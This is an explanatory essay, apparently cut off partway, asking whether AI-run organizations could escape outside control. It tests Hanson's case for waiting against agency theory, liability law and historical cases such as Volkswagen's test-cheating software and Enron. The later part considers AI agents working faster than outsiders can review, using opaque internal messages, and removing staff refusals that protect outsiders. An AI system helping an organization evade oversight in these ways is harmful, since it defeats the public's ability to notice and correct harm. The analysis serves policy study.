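# Will AI create organizations that outsiders cannot control, and when should outsiders worry?

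## What is being asked, and how do outsiders control organizations today?

Organizations, such as firms, city governments, armies and charities, are groups of people who divide up work, pass orders and information to one another, and give some members authority over the rest. The way an organization does these things is its internal structure. Most people neither own nor manage the organizations around them, and every society has ways to limit the damage organizations can do, including courts, elections, competition and the threat of a bad reputation. Artificial intelligence (AI) may allow new internal structures, such as ones in which AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out many steps with little human direction) do the work that staff do now. The question is whether the rest of society could still restrain such organizations and, if that is in doubt, when people should start to worry.

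The people who found, own or run an organization are its insiders. Outsiders are everyone else it can affect: customers, neighbours, citizens, other firms, regulators and states. Shareholders without a say in management count as outsiders, even though they own part of the firm. Outside control is outsiders' ability to notice, stop, correct or punish what an organization does.

### Hanson's argument for waiting

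In August 2017 the economist Robin Hanson argued that outsiders can mostly ignore how other people's organizations work inside. Most firms, cities and nations are far more powerful than any single person and, in Hanson's view, smarter too. Yet none has destroyed the world, small organizations survive beside large ones, and outsiders often gain from what organizations do. Hanson thought insiders already have good reason to keep their organizations under control, since a founder who loses control of a firm loses what went into building it and may also face lawsuits and retaliation from the people it has hurt.

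Outsiders rely on law, competition, social norms and politics to control organizations. They can accuse a rogue organization, its owners and its managers of breaking the law. People who feel hurt by it can reduce their dealings with it. People it has not hurt may still punish it for violating a norm, and earn their associates' approval for doing so. Political coalitions can shut it out and then turn government policy against it. Hanson stressed that outsiders mostly do not approve each action in advance or have detailed knowledge of anyone's motives. He was responding to proposals at the time for controlling future AI, which included prior approval for AI actions and motivational systems designed to make AIs want to help humanity.

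He granted that AI and other advanced technologies may give organizations new ways to structure themselves internally, that some of these may raise the chance of losing control, and that the people who introduce them therefore have reason to be cautious. He saw no clear reason for others to worry, perhaps decades or centuries ahead, when the usual restraints might well keep working and so little was known about the design and motives of future AI. He admitted that these restraints sometimes fail, citing wars, revolutions, theft and lies. He made one large exception for "foom", a local intelligence explosion in which one small AI project quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He also set aside the wish for the present generation to tightly control all future ones, which he considered a very hard problem and not obviously one worth solving.

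This is a compact argument, and it contains three claims that need separate tests:

1. The harm claim: when an organization gets out of control, the harm falls mainly on its insiders.
2. The restraint claim: law, competition, norms and politics will keep working on organizations with new internal structures.
3. The waiting claim: outsiders gain little by starting early.

The harm claim depends on the restraint claim more than it seems to. A chemical firm that poisons a river suffers for it only if somebody sues, fines or shuns the firm. Without those responses, the insiders lose whatever they had invested, and the people downstream bear the rest. Any evidence that the restraints are weakening therefore counts against both claims.

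The waiting claim is more independent. Someone could expect the restraints to fail and still prefer to wait because they think early work rests on bad guesses. Hanson gave a similar reason in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. A person who trusts the restraints might still want to begin now, because laws take a long time to write. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, disputed his premise that foom was people's main reason for urgency.

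### Two ways to lose control

The phrase "loss of control" is incomplete unless it specifies who lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It adds that control is always relative to who is in control and at what level, so one group may have lost control of a situation while another still has it. For organizations, the most important division is between insiders and outsiders, and there is a well-documented case on each side.

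Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, lost control in the insider sense on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC (2013), the US regulator of securities markets, traced the failure to an automated router, the software that sent the firm's orders to the market. In 2005 Knight had moved a piece of code, which broke a function that the firm did not intend to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 it deployed new code incorrectly, and certain orders then triggered the broken function. The router could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent more than 4 million. Knight ended up with several billion dollars in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 emails that identified an error, but the emails were not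 designed as alerts and the staff did not act on them.

Outsiders never lost control of Knight. The SEC investigated, and the firm agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and have an outside consultant review its controls. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the firm had already lost through its own mistake. The incident also disrupted the markets, so some of the harm fell outside the firm, but Hanson's harm claim fits this case well.

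In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. When those involved realized that they could not meet the limits with a car that would also sell, they used software that recognized the official test's published driving pattern and ran the emission controls properly during the test. On the road, the software cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Some staff objected to the plan at a meeting, but a head of engine development let it go ahead. The company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States.

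In this case Volkswagen did what its managers wanted, but regulators and customers could not control it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in March 2014 by publishing measurements of cars on the road, yet Volkswagen employees gave regulators misleading data for more than 18 months afterward. The company eventually pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and civil settlements brought the total to about $20 billion. Outsiders' loss of control was therefore partial and temporary, though it lasted most of a decade.

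Hanson's reassurance rests on insiders' incentive to keep control. At Volkswagen, insiders' control was the problem, because while the scheme ran, the company sold cars and other people breathed the exhaust. Staff or software that carried out every instruction perfectly would remove the risk that Knight ran, but not the risk of another Volkswagen, which they might well make worse. Insiders and outsiders can also lose control together, when an organization does something that neither its owners nor anyone else can stop.

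### Principals, agents and agency costs

Economists have a theory of the insider's side of the problem. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. ("Agent" here has an older meaning than in "AI agent".) The two have different interests, so the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

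Suppose the owner of a café lives in another town and hires a manager. The owner wants profit. The manager wants some profit too, but also wants short hours and a job for a cousin. The owner can pay a bookkeeper to check the till, which is a monitoring cost. The manager can put up a deposit as a guarantee of honesty, which is a bonding cost. The manager will still make some decisions that aren't best for the owner, and Jensen and Meckling call what the owner loses from them the residual loss. The agency cost is the sum of all three. If the bookkeeper costs $6,000 a year, the deposit costs the manager $1,000 and the remaining bad decisions cost the owner $8,000, the agency cost is $15,000. Paying a second bookkeeper $6,000 to prevent only $4,000 of losses would leave the owner worse off, so a sensible owner accepts some bad decisions.

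The worry is old. Jensen and Meckling open with Adam Smith's remark of 1776 that company directors, who manage "other people's money", will not watch over it as partners watch over their own. They also observe that the same problem occurs at every level below the top. A chief executive needs the cooperation of division heads but cannot watch them perfectly, so they too can divert something to their own ends.

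All of this is waste for owners, but it sometimes protects outsiders. A manager who wants to do something illegal also has to rely on agents, and they may stall, ask for the order in writing or tell a journalist.

Agency costs also help determine which organizations exist. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a retrospective on Jensen's work, argues that organizational forms differ in how they affect the cost of conflicting interests, so different activities end up in different forms. A technology that changes the cost of getting orders carried out should therefore change the mix of forms, which is the economic reason for taking Hanson's "new internal structures" seriously.

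However, the theory does not account well for people who have no contract with the firm. Jensen and Meckling regard a firm as a web of contracts and conclude that it makes little sense to distinguish what is inside from what is outside. That may be adequate for lenders, suppliers and customers, who have contracts. But a child who lives beside a busy road, for example, has no contract with the carmaker and needs some other form of protection.

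### The restraints, one by one

Accident law addresses this situation, in which injurers and victims have no contract with each other. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) analyzes when the threat of paying damages makes the injurer careful enough. If the injurer spends *x* on care, an accident that causes harm *h* occurs with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm caused and so bears this same total expected cost, which makes the right level of care also the one that serves the injurer's self-interest. Under the more common negligence rule, the injurer pays only if care fell below a standard set by the courts. If the courts set the right standard, the injurer takes the same level of care.

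A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause may spend too little on safety. In a hypothetical case, an accident has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm, and spending $30,000 on safety cuts that chance to 4 percent. A firm that must pay in full expects to lose $100,000 without the precaution and $70,000 with it ($30,000 plus 4 percent of $1 million), so it spends the money. A firm that owns only $200,000 cannot lose more than that, so it compares $20,000 to $38,000 and skips the precaution. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Such firms are common because of limited liability, the rule that owners can lose what they put into a company but do not owe its debts.

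Or suppose the firm is rich but hard to trace, so victims hold it liable only one time in four. It then expects to pay $25,000 without care and $40,000 with it, so it again skips the precaution. Shavell's remedy is to multiply the damages by the inverse of the chance of liability, here to $4 million. This restores the incentive to take care only if the firm has $4 million to lose, so it may not deter an injurer who is both hard to find and poor.

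Liability has other weaknesses. Victims must show that the party they sue caused their loss. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administrative costs are a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. And a negligence rule does not cover behaviour that courts find hard to judge. Shavell's example is research and development, and an organization's choice of internal structure seems to be another.

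Criminal law fills part of the gap, because people without money can still be imprisoned. But this works only if prosecutors can identify individuals to charge. When they charged six Volkswagen executives and employees, the Deputy Attorney General stressed that the conspiracy involved "flesh-and-blood individuals". The charges, unproven at that stage, rested on who had attended which meeting and who had encouraged whom to conceal what. If prosecutors find no such person, they can only fine the company, and shareholders who knew nothing about the scheme end up paying.

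Customers and competitors restrain a firm even without courts. Shavell notes that buyers who know a product's risks pay less for it, which gives the seller enough reason to make it safe even without liability. This fails when buyers don't know the risks. Volkswagen's customers thought they were buying "clean diesel", so the market rewarded the fraud. Competition also does little to solve agency problems. In Jensen and Meckling's model, a manager who owns only part of a firm runs it in a way that makes it worth less than it could be, whether or not the firm has strong competitors. The most important limit is that people who don't deal with a firm can't restrain it by taking their business elsewhere.

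Evidence from pollution suggests that concern for reputation does little to stop firms from harming strangers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the share prices of companies that broke environmental rules fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties alone would explain. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the work with newer data and again found no significant extra loss on average. They also found that legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the firms' market value. Investors do not seem to expect customers to punish a firm for harming strangers. Hanson's social norms may well have more effect in other settings.

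Regulation acts before the harm. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Regulation can work even when injurers could not pay, and it suits harms that victims cannot trace themselves. But it depends on officials being able to find out what is going on. The American regulators had a rule, a laboratory and a standard test, and Volkswagen's software evaded them because the test was predictable. The settlement later required the company to test cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to detect the cheating. At Knight, the relevant rule had existed since 2010 but did not stop the router.

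Elections back up the regulators by letting citizens replace the people who write the rules. They tend to work after a scandal. A wave of American accounting frauds around 2000 led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the duties of auditors and other watchdogs. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, remarks that the political hurry left no time to check the law's premises. The law may still have helped. People with an official duty to look for fraud revealed about 35 percent of the frauds before the law and slightly more than half afterwards, though the researchers behind these figures warned that the improvement might not last.

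Boards of directors and voting shares give some outsiders partial control over an organization. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organizations run with other people's money survive partly because some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve them and monitor the results. A board that can refuse a plan or dismiss a manager does the approving and monitoring. But it knows mostly what managers tell it, and it answers to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of the organization's neighbours.

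The remaining check is employees, who can refuse an order, resign or report it. Reporting, at least, can be measured. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) traced how 230 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees revealed 19 percent of them, the largest share, followed by industry regulators (16 percent), the media and auditors (14 percent each) and the SEC (6 percent). Employees revealed a much larger share in industries such as healthcare, where a person who reports fraud against the government can share in the money recovered. Elsewhere they risk their careers for little or no reward. At Volkswagen, engineers objected to the emissions cheating inside the company, but the discovery still came from a university.

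A sample of exposed frauds cannot show how many stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) addresses this by using the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and uncovered frauds that would otherwise have lasted longer. It estimates that in normal times only a third of corporate frauds come to light, and that about 10 percent of large listed American firms commit securities fraud in any given year. This somewhat weakens the claim that organizations mostly stay in check, but it does not refute Hanson, whose standard was control "in most important ways". An economy can evidently live with a good deal of undetected fraud, but missing two cases in three is tolerable only while each case is survivable.

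### What each restraint needs

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Outside control has the same parts. Someone must notice an organization's conduct in time to act, then find a person or body with something to lose. Much of this depends on humans willing to help.

| Restraint | A responsible party to find | Something that party can lose | Visible conduct | Time to react | Human cooperation |
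|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability | An injurer whom a court can name | Assets close to the size of the harm | The harm and its cause; under negligence, also the care taken | Acts after the harm; deters only those who foresee the bill | Some: victims who sue, witnesses |
| Criminal law | Individuals, or a company, with provable guilt | Liberty, career, money | Evidence of who knew and did what | Months or years | High: witnesses and insiders who talk |
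| Customers and rivals | A recognizable seller | Sales | Risks that buyers can understand | Long enough for buyers to switch | Buyers who care, and a rival to turn to |
| Reputation | A name that lasts | Future business | Conduct that becomes widely known | Long enough for news to spread | High: people willing to shun the firm |
| Regulation and elections | A party within the state's reach | Permission to operate, money; for officials, their posts | Honest tests and records | Before the harm for existing rules; years for new ones | Inspectors, officials, voters |
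| Boards and voting shares | Managers whom the board can dismiss | Position and pay | Accurate reports to the board | Long enough for the board to meet and act | Managers who carry out the board's decisions |
| Employees | Whoever gives the order | The labour and silence of staff | The work itself, seen from inside | Often before the harm | Total |

Everything in the table has a "time to react" too long to have helped during Knight's 45 minutes. Only the firm's own controls could have worked that fast, and outsiders could influence those only through rules written beforehand.

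The restraints also support one another. A court case may begin with an employee's documents, and customers learn from newspapers what a regulator has found. The fraud study is reassuring because different kinds of detectors found the frauds, so losing any one kind would leave most of the others in place. But every restraint in the table requires somebody to see what the organization is doing, and before Sarbanes-Oxley most of the people who first saw the frauds had no official duty to look.

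## Did earlier new forms of organization escape outside control?

Most of the restraints people rely on today were developed after the organizations they restrain, and Hanson regards that as normal. In a 2017 post, *An Outside View of AI Control*, he argued that people sometimes devise control methods in the abstract or on small test versions, but that most improvements come after they have watched real systems behave. He thinks people would have achieved little by trying to work out how to control rulers a hundred thousand years ago, or complex firms and government agencies a thousand years ago. Once those systems existed, it "wasn't at all too late" to start. He also repeats the harm claim, but limits it to peacetime and says that participants as well as founders bear the losses. He concedes that waiting has a drawback, because design features become entrenched and harder to change.

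Hanson's claim is historical, but he gives no detailed cases. Four well-documented ones are the East India Company, American railways, the trusts and holding companies that followed them, and Enron. All are notorious, which biases the sample against him, since many new ways to organize a business never needed a special law. The relevant measure in each case is the response lag, the time between the appearance of a new form and the rules that bring it back under outside control.

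### A trading company that became a government

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter for trade with Asia. The charter was its main legal restraint, and for a century and a half that was roughly adequate for a firm that bought and sold goods. Then the Company's forces won the battles of Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, and its employees came to govern Bengal and collect its revenue. The novelty was a private company with an army and a tax base, whose shareholders lived months away by sea, rather than any new machine.

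The East India Company's shareholders lost control first. According to Banglapedia's *Regulating Act, 1773*, trade with Bengal had paid attractive dividends before the conquest, but afterwards the Company ran at a loss because its employees were plundering the country for themselves. Jensen and Meckling would call the shareholders' loss an agency cost. Bengalis suffered the plunder itself, and a famine struck during it in 1769–70.

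People in London had reasons not to scrutinize the East India Company. History Home's *The Regulating Act for India, 1773* notes that many influential people held shares and that the Company paid the government £400,000 a year to keep its monopoly. Parliament intervened when the Company could no longer pay. By 1773 it owed money to the government and the Bank of England, and 15 million pounds of its tea were rotting in British warehouses.

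In the preamble to the Regulating Act, reproduced in Fordham University's *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations For The Better Management*, Parliament admitted that the charters had lacked the force "to prevent various abuses". The only injuries it mentioned were to public credit and the Company's commercial interests. The bill reproduced in Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* also has bracketed amendments containing the words "frauds", "Oppressions" and "great Scandal and Dishonour of this Nation", none of which are in the Fordham text.

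The act gave Bengal a governor-general and four counsellors, who decided by majority and supervised the Company's other Indian territories. According to Milestone Documents, it was Parliament's first attempt to repair a Crown charter by statute. Parliament went further in 1784, when it put the Company's political business under a government board. It then passed a new charter act every twenty years from 1793 to 1853, and in 1858, after a large revolt in India, the Crown took over the government of India. Parliament thus regained control of the Company, but the people whom the Company governed did not. The ruler of Bengal, who had the strongest reason to restrain the Company, had lost his chance to do so when it defeated him at Plassey.

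### Railways, the telegraph and the salaried manager

Before the 1870s, owners ran most firms in the United States themselves, from one site and with few employees (Collins 2013, *Trusts and the Origins of Antitrust Legislation*). Railways were among the few exceptions. A line hundreds of miles long needed people at distant stations to follow one timetable and report trouble at once, and no owner could watch them all. The telegraph, which Samuel Morse demonstrated between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, made such quick reporting possible. Telegraph companies built most of their lines beside railway tracks, and by the start of the Civil War in 1861 the network covered nearly the whole country. Salaried managers could now run a business across territory they seldom saw.

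Outsiders gained a great deal from the railways. Moving a ton of freight one mile cost about 15 cents by road in the 1830s and 1.5 cents by rail in 1880. Problems arose where only one railway served a district, because farmers there could not switch to a competitor. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, railways competed on long routes but not on short ones, and they gave large shippers rebates that small farmers could not get.

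State governments responded quickly but had too little power. During the 1870s a farmers' movement, the Grangers, won control of state legislatures in the West and South and passed laws to regulate the railways. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877. But the state railway commissions were ineffective and sometimes corrupt, and in 1886 the Court struck down an Illinois law, ruling that only Congress could regulate commerce between states.

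Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the following February. Railways had to charge "reasonable and just" rates, post them at every station and give ten days' notice of an increase. A new five-member commission could demand their books and call witnesses, and its members could not own railway shares. Even so, the National Archives judges that the law was not very effective. Some of its provisions encouraged competition while others penalized it, and officials found it hard to determine which rates were discriminatory. The duty to file annual reports was one of the few parts that worked well. Congress did not let the commission set maximum rates until 1906.

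### Trusts, and the limits that states had already written

American states restricted the size of corporations decades before the giant ones appeared, so the trusts are a direct test of whether early rules are wasted effort. *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age* (Lamoreaux, 2023) traces these limits to the 1840s and 1850s, when voters resented legislators who gave corporate charters to political friends. Massachusetts capped a manufacturing company's capital at $200,000 in 1851. New York let such a company exist for at most 50 years and borrow no more than its capital. Most states required regular financial reports. States also reserved the right to change or revoke charters, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1819 that a charter was a contract they could not cancel on their own. Collins explains that a corporation generally could not buy shares in another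 one without explicit permission.

Standard Oil got around all of this with a trust, an old legal device in which trustees hold property for the benefit of others. Under an agreement of 1879, rewritten in 1882, the owners of some forty companies and partnerships exchanged their holdings for certificates. Nine trustees held the underlying shares and voted them, so they could choose every company's directors and run the group as one business. The trust could hold shares in any number of companies in any state. It was not a corporation, so it needed no state's permission to exist. Today's decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which manage their rules and funds with software on a blockchain, can also start without a charter. Within three years of the 1882 agreement, the trust had closed 31 of its 52 refineries. Its details became public only in 1888, through a New York State Senate investigation,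 and by then producers of cotton oil, linseed oil, lead, whiskey and sugar had trusts too.

States could still use the old rules against the trusts. New York, California, Nebraska and Ohio all sued member companies for exceeding their charters by joining a trust. But the trusts could often escape. When Louisiana took the Cotton Oil Trust to court, the trust dissolved its Louisiana companies, moved their assets to a Rhode Island corporation and told the appeal court that there was no longer a case to hear.

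From 1888, New Jersey let its corporations own shares in other corporations. A group of firms could then combine under a holding company, a parent that owns the others, instead of using trustees. New Jersey earned fees and taxes from this, and according to Collins, other states soon loosened their own laws. Lamoreaux thinks historians have exaggerated this race to the bottom, because most states changed their laws slowly and kept much of their regulation, and some western states prosecuted trusts more vigorously after 1900 than before.

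Congress passed the Sherman Act, which banned combinations in restraint of trade, in 1890, eleven years after the first trust agreement but only two after the public learned how the trust worked. Collins calls early enforcement "virtually nonexistent". The act's drafters had manufacturing trusts in mind, not railway combinations, according to Noyes in *The Northern Securities and Standard Oil Decisions*. Yet in 1904 a bare majority of the Supreme Court applied the act to a holding company that had united competing railways, as Gordon recounts in *Northern Securities Co. v. United States 193 U.S. 197 (1904)*. In 1911 the Court upheld an order to dissolve Standard Oil, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. The act's broad wording let the Court apply it to a form of organization its drafters did not have in mind, whereas the precise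 ceilings of the 1850s had missed the trusts altogether.

### Holding companies and owners without control

The electricity industry stacked holding companies on top of one another. Suppose a local power company has $100 million in assets, half funded by bonds and preferred shares, which pay a fixed return and usually carry no vote, and half by voting shares. Whoever buys just over half of the voting shares, for about $25 million, controls the company. If the buyer is a holding company that raised its $25 million the same way, about $6.25 million buys control of the holding company and, through it, the power company. One more layer reduces that to about $1.6 million. The power company's profits have to cover fixed payments at every level, so a modest fall in its earnings can ruin the layers above.

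Samuel Insull, a former secretary to Thomas Edison, built the most famous of these pyramids. Cudahy and Henderson (2005), in *From Insull to Enron*, report that he controlled more than half a billion dollars of investment with less than $30 million in equity. They credit the structure with raising cheap capital and sending skilled engineers to towns that could not have hired them. But state commissions regulated only the local power companies, and nobody regulated the parent because it was not legally a utility. In 1927 the Supreme Court also barred states from regulating wholesale sales of power across state lines. There was little political check on Insull in Illinois, where he gave nearly $160,000 to the 1926 Senate campaign of the chairman of the state's commerce commission.

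Insull's empire went into receivership around the beginning of 1932. It had 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders. The public ultimately lost $638 million, or 24 percent of its holdings, by a later count that Cudahy and Henderson cite. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion in securities failed after the 1929 crash.

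Most of the people who lost money had owned part of the business with no real say in it. Berle and Means (1932) made this condition famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, which describes how investors in a large corporation surrender control of their wealth to whoever runs it. Tsuk (2005) complains that legal scholars remember the book for this separation of ownership from control and forget that it also warned about the power of corporations. Both readings fit Insull's case. Hanson could fairly call the shareholders participants, since they chose to buy. The households that bought the electricity had less choice, though it is less clear how much they lost. According to the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*, rates rose while production costs fell, whereas Cudahy and Henderson consider it legitimate to ask whether fees were inflated and stress that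 electricity was getting cheaper.

In 1935 Congress required public utility holding companies to register with the SEC and allowed the agency to confine each one to a single region. The SEC could also dissolve any company that had not shown within five years that it served an efficient local function, according to Karst's *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)*. The companies spent eleven years on appeals, and the last big break-up ended in 1961, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Congress repealed the law in 2005.

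### Enron's special purpose entities

A special purpose entity is a company or partnership set up for one narrow task, such as owning a building and leasing it to a single tenant. In the 1990s, accountants let a firm leave such an entity off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled it and had invested at least 3 percent of the value of its assets. An entity with $100 million in assets therefore needed only $3 million from outside, and the other $97 million could be debt that did not appear on the firm's books. Much of this guidance was developed for leases, but Enron, a Houston energy company, applied it much more broadly.

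*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), by a committee of Enron's own board, describes how Enron kept an investment fund's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron needed a new partner in the fund to keep doing this, so it helped one of its employees set up an entity called Chewco to buy the old partner's stake. Accounting rules required outside investors to provide at least 3 percent of Chewco's capital. They provided less, and Enron kept the debt off its books anyway. When Enron corrected its accounts in 2001, its reported debt rose by between $561 million and $711 million for each year from 1997 to 2000.

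Later entities "insured" Enron against losses on its investments, but their main asset was Enron's own stock. When the stock and the investments fell together, the entities could not pay. In the last two quarters of 2000, these entities supplied more than 80 percent of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings.

Several restraints on Enron failed at once. The board allowed the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to run partnerships that traded with the company, subject to controls that managers then barely applied. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, billed $5.7 million for advice on some of the deals. Enron disclosed the partnerships in its public filings, but too obscurely for readers to understand what was going on. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, and at a hearing two months later a member of the U.S. House of Representatives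 said that many thousands of people had lost their life savings. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

Prosecutors could bring cases over Enron without waiting for the new law. Cudahy and Henderson note that juries acquitted Insull and his executives, but by September 2004 prosecutors had charged 32 people over Enron and secured 15 convictions or guilty pleas. They credit those successes to the federal laws that Congress passed after Insull's collapse, about seventy years earlier.

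### How long the responses took

Each period below starts when the form of organization first had the feature that later caused trouble, which is not always when the organization began. The first end date is when the first national law on the problem was passed. The second is when the state had clearly gained more control, which takes more judgment to date.

| Form | Start | First national law | Lag | Stronger control | Lag |
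|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company as a ruler | 1757, Plassey | 1773 | 16 years | 1858, Crown takes over | 101 years |
| Railways with telegraph and salaried managers | 1861, telegraph nearly nationwide | 1887 | 26 years | 1906, power to set maximum rates | 45 years |
| Industrial trusts | 1879, first Standard Oil agreement | 1890 | 11 years | 1911, Standard Oil dissolved | 32 years |
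| Utility holding companies | 1912, Insull's Middle West Utilities | 1935 | 23 years | 1961, last big break-up | 49 years |
| Enron's special purpose entities | 1997, Chewco | 2002 | 5 years | No clear date | |

These lags would change a lot if different dates were chosen. The first is 173 years if counted from the Company's charter, and the last roughly doubles if counted from Enron's earliest special purpose entities. Five hand-picked cases cannot show that lags are getting shorter, although Enron did operate under a securities regulator that Insull never faced.

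Much of the delay often came before outsiders understood the organizations. Once the facts were out, Congress took about two years to act on the trusts, three on Insull and less than one on Enron. Farmers had known what was wrong with the railways since the 1870s, but a dispute over which government could act caused the delay there.

### Was it too late?

Parliament, Congress and the courts eventually brought all of these organizations under some control, and none could defy the state indefinitely. The corporate size limits of the 1850s also support Hanson's view of early rules. Legislators wrote them with a single overgrown corporation in mind, but the trust was a way to run forty corporations together. Legislators who tried to write a trust law in 1850 would have been guessing.

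Other early rules held up much better. The power to amend charters, the broad ban on restraints of trade and the securities laws of the 1930s stayed useful against organizations that their drafters had not pictured. In the same post, Hanson also suggests improving general institutions of control so that they can handle whatever problems the future holds. That suggestion is in tension with the idea that people can mostly wait for the new systems to appear, and the historical record favours improving the institutions first.

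What counts as "not too late" also depends on who is judging. Railway rates hurt farmers in peacetime, though the farmers had neither founded nor managed the railways. Hanson's claim does not strictly cover Bengal, because he limits it to peacetime. But the Company had been a commercial business for a century and a half before it became a conqueror, and later acts of Parliament did nothing for the people who had already died.

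Tightening control over an entrenched form of organization could also be expensive. New Jersey tightened its corporation law in 1913, lost revenue as a result, and largely reversed the change in 1917, but by then companies preferred Delaware. Control can also weaken after a government has won it. Cudahy and Henderson argue that officials give way to political pressure during booms. In their view, this had weakened the New Deal rules by the 1990s, and they expected the same to happen to the laws passed after Enron.

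Speed is a more serious problem for the inference. American railway track tripled between 1870 and 1890, or doubled about every twelve years, so even a 26-year lag covered only about two doublings. A form of organization that doubled every year would have spread everywhere it could long before a law with that lag took effect. Hanson expects an AI economy to grow much faster than today's, perhaps doubling every month. But his first guess is that social rates of change will speed up together, and he expects control methods to improve roughly as fast as the software. None of the four cases can test whether control would keep up in this way, because in all of them the lawmakers and managers were humans working at about the same pace.

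Who keeps the records also affects which cases we know about. Societies that completely lost control of an organization are less likely to have left a series of statutes regulating it, and an organization that defeats its government may be remembered as the next government. The East India Company comes close to this in Bengal, and it looks like a case of recovered control mainly because its history is usually told from Parliament's perspective. This doesn't show that total losses of control were common, but we can learn little about how often they happened from a list of regulated companies.

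## What internal structures does AI allow that human staff do not?

The leaders of the East India Company, the railways, the trusts and Enron had to find, train and pay people and get them to follow orders, and they never managed it perfectly. AI agents could loosen most of those limits. An organization could copy a trained agent, pool what the copies learn, direct thousands of agents without middle managers, work faster than outsiders can review, and send internal messages that outsiders cannot follow. Some of this already happens in 2026, and some is speculation. The economics of human hierarchies helps explain why these changes would matter.

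### How orders weaken on the way down

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, by the economist Oliver Williamson (1967), offers a reason why firms do not grow forever. One manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing firm has to add layers, and each layer loses part of what the top wanted, which Williamson called control loss. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate satisfies. If that fraction is *a* at every step and there are *k* steps below the top, the bottom layer carries out *a*<sup>*k*</sup> of the original intent.

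Suppose each layer carries out 90 percent of the intent it receives. With two layers below the chief executive, 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, survives. With six layers, only about 53 percent does.

Williamson took the idea partly from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). Bartlett had people pass a story or a drawing along a chain. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, each working from the previous sketch, it had become a recognizable cat. People in such chains were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Reports travel up a firm through the same layers, so the chief executive also knows less about what is happening at the bottom. Williamson held that control loss occurs even when everyone has the same goals, and that conflicting goals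 make it worse.

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) sets out the simplest version of the model. Every manager supervises *s* people, so a firm with *k* steps has *s*<sup>*k*</sup> production workers and produces (*as*)<sup>*k*</sup> units of output. Pay rises by a fixed ratio at each step. The firm chooses the number of steps that maximizes profit. That number is finite as long as *a* is below 1, and it grows without limit as *a* approaches 1.

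The result is very sensitive to *a*. Take a firm where each manager supervises ten people, pay rises by 50 percent at each level, and production workers earn half the value of what they would produce without control loss. If *a* is 90 percent, the most profitable firm has four steps and 10,000 production workers. If *a* is 95 percent, it has ten steps and 10 billion production workers, more than the world's population. These figures are not forecasts, because the model holds prices and wages fixed however large the firm becomes. But if Williamson is even roughly right, a technology that makes subordinates slightly more faithful could make firms much larger.

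Mookherjee objects that the model does not explain where the loss comes from, which matters a great deal to outsiders. Suppose subordinates understand 95 percent of what their superiors want and are willing to do 95 percent of what they understand, so that each step keeps about 90 percent. Over six steps, 54 percent survives. Perfect understanding alone would raise this to 74 percent, and few outsiders would object. Adding perfect willingness would raise it to 100 percent, but this would eliminate both laziness and refusals that protect outsiders, such as an engineer's refusal to install software that cheats an emissions test.

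### Copying a trained worker

A firm that wants another thousand engineers has to recruit them and wait months or years while they learn the job. An AI developer trains a model once and saves it as a file, and a firm can then run as many copies as its computing budget allows. If training costs $100 million, the training cost per copy is $100,000 for a thousand copies and $100 for a million, plus the cost of running them.

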